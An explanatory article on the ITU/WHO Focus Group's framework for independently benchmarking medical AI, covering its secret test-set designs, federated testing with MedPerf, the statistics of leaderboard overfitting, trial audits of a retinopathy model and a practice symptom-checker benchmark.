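# The FG-AI4H benchmarking framework for health AI and the 2019 Lancet paper by Wiegand and colleagues

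## The proposal for an independent test of health AI

The ITU/WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H) was an open group of researchers, doctors, companies and officials that worked from July 2018 to September 2023 on a common way of testing medical AI. Two United Nations agencies ran it: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with information and communication technology, and the World Health Organization (WHO). The group's central proposal was that developers should give their finished models to an independent body, which would run them on patient data the developers had never seen and report the scores. The group's leaders described the plan in a short paper in 2018 and presented it to medical readers in The Lancet in March 2019.

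### From a photograph to a decision

A medical AI model takes data about a patient and returns an answer. In slides from January 2019, Markus Wenzel of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, who chaired the group's operations working group, wrote this as y = f(x), where x is the data, y the answer and f the model. The data may be an X-ray, a typed description of symptoms, a set of laboratory results or a heart trace. The answer may be a code from the International Classification of Diseases, a treatment, or a level of urgency.

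For example, one of the first eight use cases the group chose to study was diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina, at the back of the eye, caused by diabetes. It is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. England's screening programme has to grade more than 12 million retinal photographs a year by hand, according to Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. For a model that takes over part of this work, x is a patient's photographs and y is "refer to a specialist" or "do not refer".

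To build such a model, developers collect photographs that specialists have already graded, and an automated procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run into the billions, until its answers match the grades. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018), the short paper that first laid out the group's plan, points out that nobody can describe simply how the resulting network works. A buyer therefore learns little from inspecting the network and has to judge it by how it performs on test cases.

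Two numbers usually express that performance. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them need a specialist. A model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 90 of the 100, misses 10, and also sends 180 healthy people to hospital for nothing. (A model that always answered "do not refer" would be right about 900 people out of 1,000, and useless.)

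### Why a developer's own results can mislead

Developers normally test a model on data they have kept out of its training, because a model can overfit, which means it fits particular data so closely that it does worse on new cases. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a model stores the right answer for each test case and scores very well, but fails on new patients.

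Testing a model on photographs held back from training guards against memorization. But all the developer's photographs may come from the same few clinics, the same make of camera or a similar mix of patients. A model learns only the patterns in its training data, so its score on test photographs from the same source is little evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from outside the setting in which it was developed. Scores can drop noticeably. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, a review of what eye images can reveal about chronic disease, describes a model that predicts who will develop diabetic retinopathy within two years. Its area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random person who develops the disease above a random person who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).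 The AUC was 0.79 in the internal test and 0.70 in the external one. The change of setting may not explain the whole drop, since the external test also used one photograph field where the internal test used three.

A test on external data is not necessarily independent, because the developer may run it. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of published studies, found that only 43 of them (52%) included external validation. The reviewers could identify the product or its developer in 31 of the 43. Sixteen of those 31 studies declared a conflict of interest involving the software or the company behind it, and the company had paid for nine of the sixteen. These conflicts do not make the results wrong, but in-house testing has a further problem, according to the ITU's 2023 document. Each developer collects, selects and cleans its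 own test data, so two products with the same advertised score may not be equally good.

A benchmark, a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule used to compare models, is meant to fix that. Rudnicka and colleagues later ran a test much like the one FG-AI4H had in mind, on 1.2 million photographs from North East London that no developer had used for training. They invited the makers of 25 systems that held, or might soon hold, European certification as medical devices, and eight took part. The makers who declined were presumably less confident in their systems. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the false alarm rate among people with no visible retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. According to ICEH's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a report from a London eye-health centre on a similar study with Tanzanian photographs,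 comparisons that name the products remain uncommon, and health services find it hard to choose without them.

### Who set up the group, and what it could decide

The idea for the group came up in May 2018 at AI for Good, an ITU event in Geneva, according to ITU's *Onboarding document* for new members. The ITU's Study Group 16, a standing committee for multimedia technology that also covers e-health, created the group in Ljubljana that July. The ITU (2018) named Thomas Wiegand, of Fraunhofer HHI, as chairman. His first vice-chairmen came from the WHO, the Swiss university EPFL and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). About 106 people attended the opening workshop and meeting at WHO headquarters that September.

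In his slides for that occasion, *ITU / WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, Wiegand (2018) began with the shortage of health workers, which a growing and ageing population will make worse, and the spread of smartphones that could carry diagnostic software almost anywhere. The terms of reference that the ITU (2018) had approved in July added that AI already matched human accuracy on some medical images, yet health services rarely used it on a global scale. A later ITU briefing, *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019), attributed much of this to certification. It argued that regulators were equipped to certify tools that help medics with an analysis but not tools that perform the analysis themselves, and that a trusted benchmark would give them a basis for certifying them. This somewhat overstated the gap, since the US Food and Drug Administration was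 already beginning to permit AI-based devices, as Wenzel and Wiegand (2019) noted in *Towards International Standards for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Health*.

The ITU describes a focus group as an "arms-length" entity that chooses its own membership, working methods, financing and type of output. Its documents do not have the status of ITU Recommendations, the agency's formal standards. The parent study group can upgrade them through its normal approval procedure, but according to *Focus groups* (2016), the ITU rules in force in 2018, study groups had commonly needed to rework such documents first because many focus group members had never written a technical specification. FG-AI4H could agree by consensus on how to test a retinopathy model, but it could not oblige any developer to take the test, and licensing the model remained a matter for regulators. At their first meeting,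 the members clarified that the group would supply the WHO with material for national guidance on health AI but would not write the guidance itself.

FG-AI4H divided its work between topic groups and working groups. Each topic group took one area of health and defined the task, data and metrics for it. The ophthalmology group, for example, would have to decide which grade of retinopathy warrants referral and how many photographs a fair test needs. Anyone could join, and competing companies sat in the same topic group. Working groups handled issues common to all topics, such as ethics, regulation, data handling and clinical evaluation (testing whether a system works safely and helps patients when used in care). The first meeting created only two working groups, for operations and health requirements. By the end there were seven working groups and 24 topic groups, according to the group's final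 report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*.

### The six steps of the 2018 pipeline

Salathé and colleagues proposed one procedure for all these topics, based on a secret test set. The following example applies it to retinopathy.

1. FG-AI4H helps to create public collections of good data wherever it can, here graded retinal photographs, so that small teams can take part as well as large companies.
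2. Developers train their models on these photographs and on any private data they have. They know the exact task and the scoring measure beforehand.
3. They submit the models to a benchmarking platform. The paper suggests crowdAI, a website for machine-learning contests. The platform checks that each model is eligible, for example that it stays within limits on running time and memory.
4. The platform runs the eligible models on secret photographs. A subgroup of FG-AI4H assembles and looks after this set, whose grades serve as the gold standard.
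5. The developer receives the results and can use them to improve the model.
6. The platform ranks the models on a central leaderboard, or simply passes or fails them. The subgroup can set baselines for comparison.

In step 3 developers hand over the model itself, where they might instead have received the photographs and sent back answers. Members had discussed this at the first meeting, using snakebites as their example, and ITU's *Report of FG-AI4H Meeting A (Geneva, 26-27 September 2018)* (2018) records the view that submitting models was the ultimate solution to cheating. (The group later weighed three ways of running the test, one of which leaves the model with its developer.)

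For the pass mark in step 6, Salathé and colleagues wanted each health area to find out how professionals score on the same test data, and then to set one rate at which an AI system would be acceptable as a decision aid and another at which it could operate on its own. They also wanted rules for acceptable failure, such as alerting a human when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. These are medical judgments about how many missed cases are tolerable, and a test procedure cannot supply them. The members ran into the same difficulty with the word "standard". According to the report of the first meeting, it means a technical specification in technology, while in health it commonly means a minimum level of accuracy. The proposal called for both a technical specification and a minimum level of accuracy.

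The paper also said that the group would not specify the AI algorithms, standardize medical data formats, or set performance criteria for the hardware. The benchmark needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company could take part without disclosing how its model works. The list of qualities to measure was still ambitious, and included accuracy, robustness, absence of bias, explainability, running time and cost. Accuracy can be measured directly by comparing a model's answers with the graders' answers, but the paper did not say how to score explainability.

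### What the Lancet paper added

Wiegand, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) presented the plan to doctors in *WHO and ITU establish benchmarking process for artificial intelligence in health*. The Lancet published it online on 29 March 2019 and in print on 6 July. It is a three-page comment, a format for announcements and opinion, and it reports no test results. Three of its eight authors worked at Fraunhofer HHI and Technische Universität Berlin, two at the WHO, and the others at EPFL, CAICT and The Lancet. Six of the eight, including Naomi Lee of The Lancet, were the group's chairman or vice-chairmen, so publication in the journal is not an outside endorsement.

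Fraunhofer HHI announced the comment ten days later in *Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019), the source for the process described here. Much of the process matches the 2018 pipeline, including the confidential test data and the submission of models to an online platform. The new emphasis was that the test data were to come from several sources, so that the test could show whether a model performs well across different populations and health systems.

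This matters a good deal for retinopathy because the amount of pigment in the retina affects the quality of a photograph, and a model trained mainly on White patients may do worse on others. In the London test, where 41% of the screened population was South Asian and 17% Black, the false-alarm rate of a single system differed between groups of patients by 0.5 to 44 percentage points, which an average over all patients would have hidden. Health systems also differ, and according to the ITU's 2019 briefing, false positives are a particular problem where services are already under strain.

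Fraunhofer HHI also advised comparing the model with a clinician working alone and with a clinician using the AI, on the same task. The 2018 paper had covered only how professionals score. Comparison with unaided clinicians helps readers interpret a model's score. In English screening, for instance, human graders count as adequate if their sensitivity is above 85%, a standard that the weakest of the eight systems in London, at 83.7%, would narrowly miss. Testing clinicians with the AI's help is closer to actual use, since most models are used to advise someone. A model that raises too many false alarms may score well on sensitivity but do little good because, according to the ITU's 2023 document, staff start to ignore it.

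In April 2019 most of this was still a plan, although the comment's title used the word "establish". The topic groups were still agreeing on a practical way to begin, and developers would be able to submit models online once the procedure was in place. That December, Wenzel's *Towards International Standards for the Evaluation of AI for Health* presented figures from a first proof-of-concept test, which involved one model and 80 annotated microscope images.

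## Undisclosed test data and three ways to run the test

FG-AI4H's evaluation document, DEL07, which ITU published in 2023, describes three ways to run the test. (DEL stands for deliverable, the group's name for its numbered reports.) All three had already appeared in a May 2020 draft, ITU's *Updated DEL07* (2020). They differ mainly in whether the developer or the hospital has to give something up.

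### Why the photographs stay secret too

Organizers of machine-learning competitions usually hide only the answers to the test cases. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), participants receive both inputs and answers for the training cases, but only inputs for the test cases. They can run their models on their own computers and upload their predictions, so the organizers don't need to run their software.

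DEL07 withholds the inputs as well. Otherwise a company could download the unlabelled retinal photographs in the test, pay ophthalmologists to grade them, and overfit its model to the test.

A developer could exploit the test photographs even without the ophthalmologists' labels. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) describes a trick from Kaggle contests, in which a competitor trains a second model to tell training cases from test cases. An AUC of 0.5 means that the second model can't tell the two sets apart. A higher AUC means that the sets differ, perhaps because the test photographs were taken with a different camera, and the competitor can adjust the main model to suit the test set. Withholding the test photographs prevents this and keeps patients' data private, but then somebody other than the developer has to run the model.

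### One submission through the closed environment

In DEL07's main design, a trusted third party runs the model in a closed environment with no internet connection. The platform has three components. Staff create benchmarks in the administrative backend, which also stores the test data, user accounts and results. The public frontend is a website for developers. In the execution environment, a manager program assigns work to a pool of servers, which run the submitted models.

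A company with a retinopathy model would start at the frontend, where it signs up for the task and downloads the instructions, any public photographs, and a small mock-up of the execution environment with a few example inputs. The company can use the mock-up to find faults in its software before submitting. It then packs everything needed to run the model into one file, along with a list of the operating system, programming language and libraries the model requires. It uploads this package and a separate document about the model over an encrypted connection.

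The backend puts the package in a queue. When a server has room, the execution manager starts a new container or virtual machine on it (in effect, a sealed-off computer within the computer), installs the listed software, and loads the test photographs and the model. This machine must never connect to a public network, so the platform would presumably need its own copies of the common software libraries. The machine also must not connect to machines running other companies' models, because the models may be trade secrets.

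The model receives the photographs through a local connection and returns a grade for each. It has no access to the specialists' grades. A separate program, which the model must not be able to influence, compares the two sets of grades and calculates the metrics the topic group has chosen. The backend then receives the results and can show them to the company, the organizers and selected experts. It might also show them in an anonymous ranking.

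Crashes are hard to debug under these rules. If a model fails on one photograph, the company will want to see that photograph, or at least a detailed error log, but DEL07 forbids error handling that leaks anything about the test data. The imitation environment should catch many faults beforehand, though probably not one that only an unusual image triggers.

ITU weighed two places to host the platform. In a private data centre, only the trusted third party holds the patient data and models, and DEL07 favours this option for its security. But somebody has to manage the centre, and because demand peaks just after each deadline, the operator would have to keep enough servers for the peak and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. A public cloud such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon AWS rents out machines by the minute and is professionally managed, but it involves another company. The preference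 for a private centre makes sense because the platform depends on hospitals and developers handing over data and models they would rather keep to themselves.

Some developers may still refuse to submit their products. DEL07 acknowledges that companies cannot always submit commercial products, which may contain valuable intellectual property or be hard to package in a container. This is a serious limitation because health services most need to compare products already on sale.

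### Leaving the model or the data at home

Validation via interface leaves the model on the developer's computers. The platform sends test cases over the internet, the model returns its answers, and the platform scores them. This protects trade secrets, but the developer can keep every case the platform sends. The topic group on symptom assessment chose this method.

The organizers therefore need new cases for every round. Otherwise, a developer could store the cases from one round, have doctors label them, retrain the model on them and score better in the next round. All competitors also have to take the test at the same time. If a company could enter model A in March and model B in June, it could use the March cases to prepare model B. Each competitor may enter only one model at a time, because if the platform sends the cases one by one in random order, a company with two entries could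 pass cases from one to the other during the session.

New test cases take considerable work to produce. A doctor can write a new description of a patient with chest pain, but new retinal photographs require new patients and new grading. DEL07 suggests that generative models might produce realistic artificial cases in some areas. The platform also cannot check whether the answers it receives come from an AI system. A company could have a doctor answer the cases, and a short time limit would make this harder but not impossible.

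In federated benchmarking, each hospital receives the model, runs it on its own data, and returns only the results to the organizer. Hospitals do not have to release any records, and nobody has to prepare large datasets for transfer. However, the developer has to trust many sites instead of one. Someone at a hospital might copy the model, train an imitation on its answers to large numbers of cases, or use it to reconstruct some of its training data. A hospital that has entered its own model could also add noise to the test data that nobody would notice but that makes competitors' models fail.

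DEL07's remedies are to seal the model in a container with blocked communication ports, log every use of the model, and check that all models have processed the same data.

| | Closed environment | Validation via interface | Federated benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | Trusted third party | Developer | Each hospital, in a sealed container |
| Who holds the test data | Trusted third party | Trusted third party, and every developer once the test has begun | The hospitals |
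| What could leak | Model or data, if the operator's security fails | The test cases | The model, and through it some of its training data |
| Main cost | Secure servers, idle between deadlines | New cases for every round | Installation and support at every site |
| Whose concern it meets | Organizers who fear cheating | Developers with trade secrets | Hospitals that cannot release patient data |

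### MedPerf, a working federated system

MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, has built a federated platform called MedPerf. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*.

A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, defines each benchmark, much as an FG-AI4H topic group would. One type of container prepares a hospital's data, a second holds a model, and a third calculates the metrics. A central server records which models may run on which datasets and what the results were, but it stores neither patient data nor code. The hospital downloads the containers and runs them locally, without needing a network connection during the test. It sends back the results only if it approves them, which should reassure hospitals but also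 lets them withhold results they dislike.

The pilot studies covered outlining brain tumours and the pancreas on scans, recognising stages in surgical videos, and running a trial in the cloud. The brain tumour and pancreas studies used public datasets, each standing in for a hospital, so they tested the software more than the models. The surgical study included private videos.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge of 2022 was a much harder trial, in which 32 institutions on six continents ran 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The test covered 2,625 patients, more than four times as many as in the test set of an earlier contest that kept its data in one place. At most institutions, the top model's median score for overlap with the reference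 outlines was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The model did worse at several others, and it failed on individual patients even at institutions that had contributed training data.

All 41 models together needed 86 hours to process 100 patients on a machine with one graphics processor, so computing time was not a major obstacle. Installation was harder and took several weeks of emails, video calls and shared log files. Even then, five institutions could run only some of the models.

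The organizers also had trouble checking data that they could not see. After the contest, 16 institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 patients, and one of the organizers looked through them. The reference outlines or images for 125 patients (10.4%) had major errors, such as empty outlines and duplicate scans. Excluding these patients made little difference to the results, but the organizers could not look through the scans at the other 16 institutions. They had also asked institutions in the federation to start from outlines drawn by earlier AI models and correct them by hand. This saves a lot of work but may favour new models of a similar design.

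Since then, MedPerf has again been used mainly for brain tumours. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had registered data for a second FeTS study by August 2024. MLCommons had also connected MedPerf to Intel's OpenFL software so that hospitals could train a model together as well as test one, though *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), an outside comparison of such systems, still classes MedPerf as a tool for evaluation only. The second FeTS study's model was trained on 10,208 scans at 53 sites. Seven sites in North America and Europe tested it on 1,568 scans through a new browser version of MedPerf, which MLCommons built partly for clinicians without technical training. The principal investigator said that the sites had needed no live support. This was a clear improvement on 2022, although seven sites are also easier to manage than 32.

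Protecting the developers' models took longer, and in 2023 Karargyris and colleagues listed it as still in development. They also wanted to include models available only over the internet, such as GPT-4, through a container that forwards each case to the model's owner. This has the same weakness as validation via interface. The owner may guarantee that it complies with privacy law, which protects the patients, but the organizers could not safely reuse the cases based on that guarantee alone.

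In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that hides the model and the data from everyone, including the hospitals and Google (Mitchell 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). It relies on processors that keep a running program's memory encrypted. The hardware must prove cryptographically that it is running the approved code before the system releases any patient data. Because the test runs on Google's machines, this version is closer to DEL07's closed environment than to the original MedPerf. It also weakens DEL07's case against the public cloud. Participants still have to trust the hardware and whoever approves the code.

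Later that month Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) described a similar pilot outside medicine in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google and several outside organizations, including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested one of Google's Gemini models on questions that Google could not see, while the model's internal numbers were hidden from the evaluators. If the method works as well for medical products, companies will have much less reason to refuse a closed test.

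### What the scores give away

Encrypted hardware does not stop information from leaving through the scores. Suppose that 100 companies submit models that are all equally good. Each is right for 80% of patients in the long run, and they make their errors independently. The hidden test set has 1,000 cases. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a model's measured and true accuracy, is then

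√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

The best of 100 such scores will usually lie about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winner scores about 83%, even though nobody has cheated or seen a test case. On 1,000 new cases, the winner would most likely score about 80%. With 80 cases, the size of the group's first proof-of-concept test, the best of the 100 would score about 90%. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so their scores would lie closer together and the winner's advantage would be smaller.

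The same arithmetic applies to one company that submits 100 versions of its model and advertises the best score. If the company can submit only five versions, its best score will be about 81.5%. This is one reason DEL07 requires that administrators be able to limit how often a developer submits to a benchmark, though it lets them choose the limit.

Feedback between submissions makes this worse. Suppose a small change to the model alters its answers on 20 of the 1,000 hidden cases but, on average, brings no benefit to patients. By luck, it might correct 13 wrong answers and spoil 7 right ones, raising the score by 0.6 points, so the developer keeps it. A change that happens to lower the score is discarded. After a few dozen rounds, the model is noticeably better on the hidden cases and no better on any others. ITU says the limit exists because developers can overfit to hidden data by watching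 which changes raise the score.

Some submissions serve only to extract information about the undisclosed test data, a practice known as leaderboard probing. ITU's test specification mentions dummy models that do this. For example, a company could submit a retinopathy model that always answers "do not refer". If its accuracy is 90%, then 90% of the hidden patients do not need a specialist, and the company can adjust how readily its real model refers patients. If the platform reported only sensitivity and specificity, the dummy would score 0% and 100% whatever the mix of patients, and the company would learn nothing. Under the specification, organizers should check their metrics and their treatment of missing answers for such weaknesses.

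Competition organizers have other defences, such as rounding the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) called these fixes poorly understood and proposed an algorithm with mathematical guarantees. The algorithm reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the same team's previous best, which hides small gains due to luck. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* found a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small, as medical test sets often are.

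This conflicts with the 2018 pipeline, in which developers were to receive their results and use them to improve their models. One solution is to use separate data for feedback and for final testing. In the FeTS challenge, participants could check their progress on a validation set, and the organizers ran only each team's last submission before the deadline on the private test data. That works well for a one-time contest. But under DEL07, the platform should also retest products whenever their developers update them, perhaps for years, and each reported score reveals a little more about the hidden cases. The test specification therefore calls for regular changes of test data. A closed environment would need fresh cases too, though less often than validation via interface.

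## The assessment platform and the trial audits

FG-AI4H began to build its assessment platform at a two-day workshop at Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin in January 2020. According to ITU's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Health Standardized Assessment Framework*, the group planned to install existing benchmarking software on a server as a sandbox and to collect methods for judging models and test data. When the group closed in September 2023, it had working software, a set of trial audits and some practice scores. Its eye and symptom groups had not yet tested a real product on undisclosed data.

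### From a sandbox to a prototype

The Open Code Initiative (OCI), originally called the Open Code Project, took on the software after the group's meeting in May 2020. ITU lists Marc Lecoultre, of the Swiss firm MLLab, as its leader. The team spent the summer on requirements and was ready to start just before the next meeting at the end of September. It aimed to show a first prototype at the meeting of 27–29 January 2021.

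The team's report to that meeting, ITU's *Open Code Project Status Update* (2021), gives two reasons for building the platform. The first is what the team called the arbiter problem. Companies don't want to share their data or models, so regulators can't inspect either, and a neutral platform could act as an intermediary. The second is that each country has its own rules for medical AI, which makes approval expensive for a company that sells in many of them. The team proposed translating each country's requirements into automated tests, so that a retinopathy company could, in principle, submit its model once and learn which countries' requirements it met. This can work only for requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum sensitivity, and the prototype did not yet include any country's rules.

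The team built the testing part on EvalAI, an open-source system for running machine-learning contests, which could already manage benchmarks and accept models packaged in containers. A company would upload its model with a completed questionnaire and receive the scores. It could then request a digitally signed report and decide whether to publish it. Letting companies decide probably makes them more willing to take part, but it also lets them hide a bad result.

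EvalAI ran on Amazon's cloud, so the team used it too, although it wanted to avoid depending on proprietary services. The team planned to reconsider the choice after the prototype, and by late 2021 a demonstration version ran on infrastructure that the ITU provided.

The original plan had six software packages, but the teams soon merged some of them. This is how the work stood in January 2021:

| Package | Purpose | State in January 2021 |
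|---|---|---|
| Core | Logins, access rights, servers | Running on Amazon's cloud |
| Data acquisition and storage (two packages, merged) | Uploading, describing and protecting datasets | Web form for uploading a dataset, with encrypted storage |
| Annotation | Letting medical experts label data | A leader and one other member; no software described |
| Evaluation (merged with the package for running models) | Running models and calculating scores | Adapted version of EvalAI; no retinopathy test yet |
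| Reporting | Presenting results to companies, regulators and doctors | Web application with a specimen retinopathy report |

Members of the ophthalmology group registered on the platform, set up a practice contest with text predictions and entered it themselves. The next step was to write the scoring program for a retinopathy model and take the model through the whole cycle, from questionnaire to results. Judging by the 2025 final report, the group never completed this step. According to ITU, it still had to test a packaged model on images and obtain an undisclosed test set. The missing test set is the more serious gap because better software could not have replaced it.

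The OCI later added a package for federated training, which lets developers train a model without moving the data. ITU describes the result as a running platform with a proof of concept. According to ITU, more than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals from five continents worked on it. The topic groups on symptoms, falls and neurological disorders helped improve the packages for collecting and labelling data.

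### Auditing a model

The platform's questionnaire came from a second line of work, on audits. An audit examines one model in detail, whereas a benchmark compares many. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, divide an audit into technical, clinical and regulatory parts. An auditor might ask whether a model still works on blurred images, whether the patients in the test data resemble those who will use it, and whether the maker has met the legal requirements. The authors wanted an independent body, perhaps one appointed by a government, to carry out the audits, though a developer could use the same methods in-house.

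A trial audit applies a draft procedure to a real model, mainly to find out whether the procedure works. Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *ML4H Auditing*, carried out three:

- A company in the United States and India supplied a neural network that separates normal retinal photographs from those with diabetic retinopathy.
- Neuroscientists in Switzerland supplied models that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy older adults, using age, sex and the volumes of brain regions on MRI scans.
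- A team in Germany supplied a network that sorts images of single white blood cells into 15 types, to help diagnose leukaemia.

The auditors chose these models because the developers could share the models and test data. The audits therefore lacked the undisclosed test data that the Lancet paper had proposed. They could expose weaknesses in a model but not show whether it would be as accurate at another hospital.

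In each audit, the developer handed over the model and data and answered a questionnaire on matters such as intended use, data sources, ethics and known limitations. The auditors then studied the answers, ran their tests, and wrote up the results on a standard report card.

The questionnaire alone revealed a basic fault in the retinopathy model. The developers said the model was meant to help detect retinopathy early, in primary care, but it had learned only to tell normal photographs from diseased ones. The auditors pointed out that this is not the same as detecting the disease at an early stage. A leaderboard would not have revealed the fault, because a model can score well on a task that doesn't match its intended use.

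The data had gaps as well. Of the people in the test set, 63.4% had a recorded diabetes duration of zero years, and it was unclear whether they had diabetes. The auditors also did not learn how many ophthalmologists had graded the photographs or what kind of clinic the photographs came from. The developers had removed ungradable images, though a primary care clinic would certainly produce some. They also reported that the model performed about as well as a clinician and had been externally validated, but gave few details of either.

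The auditors then checked whether the model made more mistakes in some groups than in others. They looked mainly at the false negative rate, which is the share of diseased people the model misses, and the false omission rate, which is the share of people with a negative result who have the disease. For each, they divided a group's rate by the rate in the largest group and counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. For example, if the model misses 20% of cases in the largest group, missing between 16% and 25% in another group counts as fair.

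By this rule, the model was unfair to several age groups, with the highest error rates among people aged 70 and over. It also did worse for men than for women, even though women made up only 34.2% of the data. Every group by length of diabetes failed the test too, apart from the reference group. But one of these, people with 30 or more years of diabetes, had only six members, and the model had made no mistakes on them. A ratio of zero counts as unfair under the rule, so a small group can fail through good luck as easily as through bad. The over-70s were also few in number, and the auditors recommended further analysis before drawing conclusions. (They couldn't run this check on the leukaemia model at all, because its images came without information about the patients.)

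A third set of tests altered the photographs, at three strengths for each kind of alteration. Let E be the error on the original photographs and E₁, E₂ and E₃ the errors at the three strengths. The corruption error is then

(E₁ + E₂ + E₃ − 3E) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃),

which is the part of the error on altered photographs that exceeds the original error. A value of 0 means that the alteration did no harm. The original error was 0.22. Some of the results were:

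| Alteration | Average error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Coarser pixels | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| JPEG compression | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Frost | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Frost is hardly relevant to retinal images, but brightness, blur and compression vary between clinics, and the model performed badly with all three. The highest figures are a little strange, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong only half the time. The auditors may have measured something other than the share of wrong answers. I'd trust the ranking of the alterations more than the exact values.

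Finally, the auditors produced maps of the parts of each photograph that had influenced the model's answer. The maps were mostly noise, with no focus on relevant features such as arteries, and the auditors advised the developers to investigate.

Oala and colleagues reported no further audited models in their 2021 article, but they announced a special issue of the *Journal of Medical Systems* to attract more trial audits. They also named some practical obstacles. Hospitals often don't record which device took an image, so an auditor can't check whether a model works equally well across devices. Professional auditors also have limited time and money, so the group's regulatory checklist marks the items to check first.

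### A practice benchmark for symptom checkers

The topic group on symptom assessment came closer than the ophthalmology group to a working benchmark. A symptom checker is an app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible conditions and how urgently to seek care. The German company Ada Health proposed the topic, and its employee Henry Hoffmann led the group from January 2019. Other members included Babylon Health, Healthily and Isabel Healthcare from Britain, Infermedica from Poland, Baidu from China, 1DOC3 from Colombia and Inspired Ideas from Tanzania.

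Ada Health counted 14 member companies in *Progress towards an MVP to globally benchmark AI symptom assessments* (2020) and expected a test of their actual AI on real-world data later that year. The pandemic then drew many of them into other work. According to the group's final report, ITU's *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on Symptom assessment (TG-Symptom)* (DEL10.14, 2023), membership eventually reached 22 companies, three of which were still active in 2023.

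At a workshop in London in July 2019, the group's doctors began by drawing up a table of 11 conditions that cause abdominal pain, 10 symptoms and one risk factor, with rough probabilities linking them. A program then invented patients from the table. It picked an age between 18 and 80, a sex and a condition, then drew symptoms according to how often they accompany that condition. It left out each symptom with a probability of 20% and marked a tenth of the rest as "unsure". The doctors also wrote 12 cases by hand.

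One of these shows how hard it is to define a right answer. A 25-year-old man has vomiting, diarrhoea and cramping pain in the middle of his abdomen, but no fever. The expected answer is viral gastroenteritis, with advice to look after himself at home, but he actually has appendicitis. A symptom checker that gives the sensible answer is wrong about this patient, so the benchmark's designers have to decide which answer to score as correct.

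The companies entered "toy AIs", simple programs they wrote only for this table, rather than their products. They ran these programs on their own servers, while Babylon hosted the benchmark. Later versions added details such as the location of a pain, as well as a tool for entering cases and, finally, a connection to the OCI platform.

For the last trial, Hoffmann generated 1,000 artificial cases, and the published scores cover 100 of them. A script sent the cases to the toy AIs and saved their answers. Hoffmann then uploaded the answers by hand and copied the scores from the leaderboard, so the OCI platform only scored the answers. Its scores matched those the group calculated on its own computers, except for one triage measure that the platform failed to compute.

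| Toy AI | Correct condition first | In top three | In top ten | Correct urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, version 1.1 | 77% | 89% | 96% | 88% |
| Infermedica | 74% | 89% | 97% | 85% |
| Healthily | 74% | 87% | 92% | 74% |
| Random answers | 4% | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Ada, version 1.2 | 79% | 91% | 98% | 89% |
| Ada, version 1.2, with standard medical codes | 56% | 76% | 85% | 85% |

These scores are not evidence of how well the companies' products work. Every participant knew the table that generated the cases, so the test data was effectively disclosed. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so Ada's 3-point lead over Infermedica could easily be chance.

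The random program's scores suggest a possible bug. With about ten conditions to choose from, it should name the right one first in roughly 10% of cases. It did so in 4%, which might be bad luck. But ten different guesses should nearly always include the right condition, and its guesses included it in only 11% of cases. Perhaps it returned fewer than ten guesses. The group noticed that the program did worse than chance and wanted to rule out a scoring error.

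Each company has its own vocabulary of symptoms, so a shared benchmark needs a common one. The group tried SNOMED, a standard set of medical codes, and built a version of Ada's toy AI that received its cases in this form (last row of the table). The share of correct first answers fell from 79% to 56%, which the group attributed to an incomplete translation of symptom details. A real benchmark would need about 1,000 symptoms, and every company would have to translate them into its own vocabulary. If one company translated more carefully than another, its product would look better at diagnosis.

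Writing the cases was difficult too. In one exercise, several doctors independently encoded the same three cases, then met to work out why their versions differed. For a real benchmark, the companies could not see the cases beforehand and so could not check the quality of the cases. The group's solution was to give outside doctors detailed instructions and have other doctors review their work.

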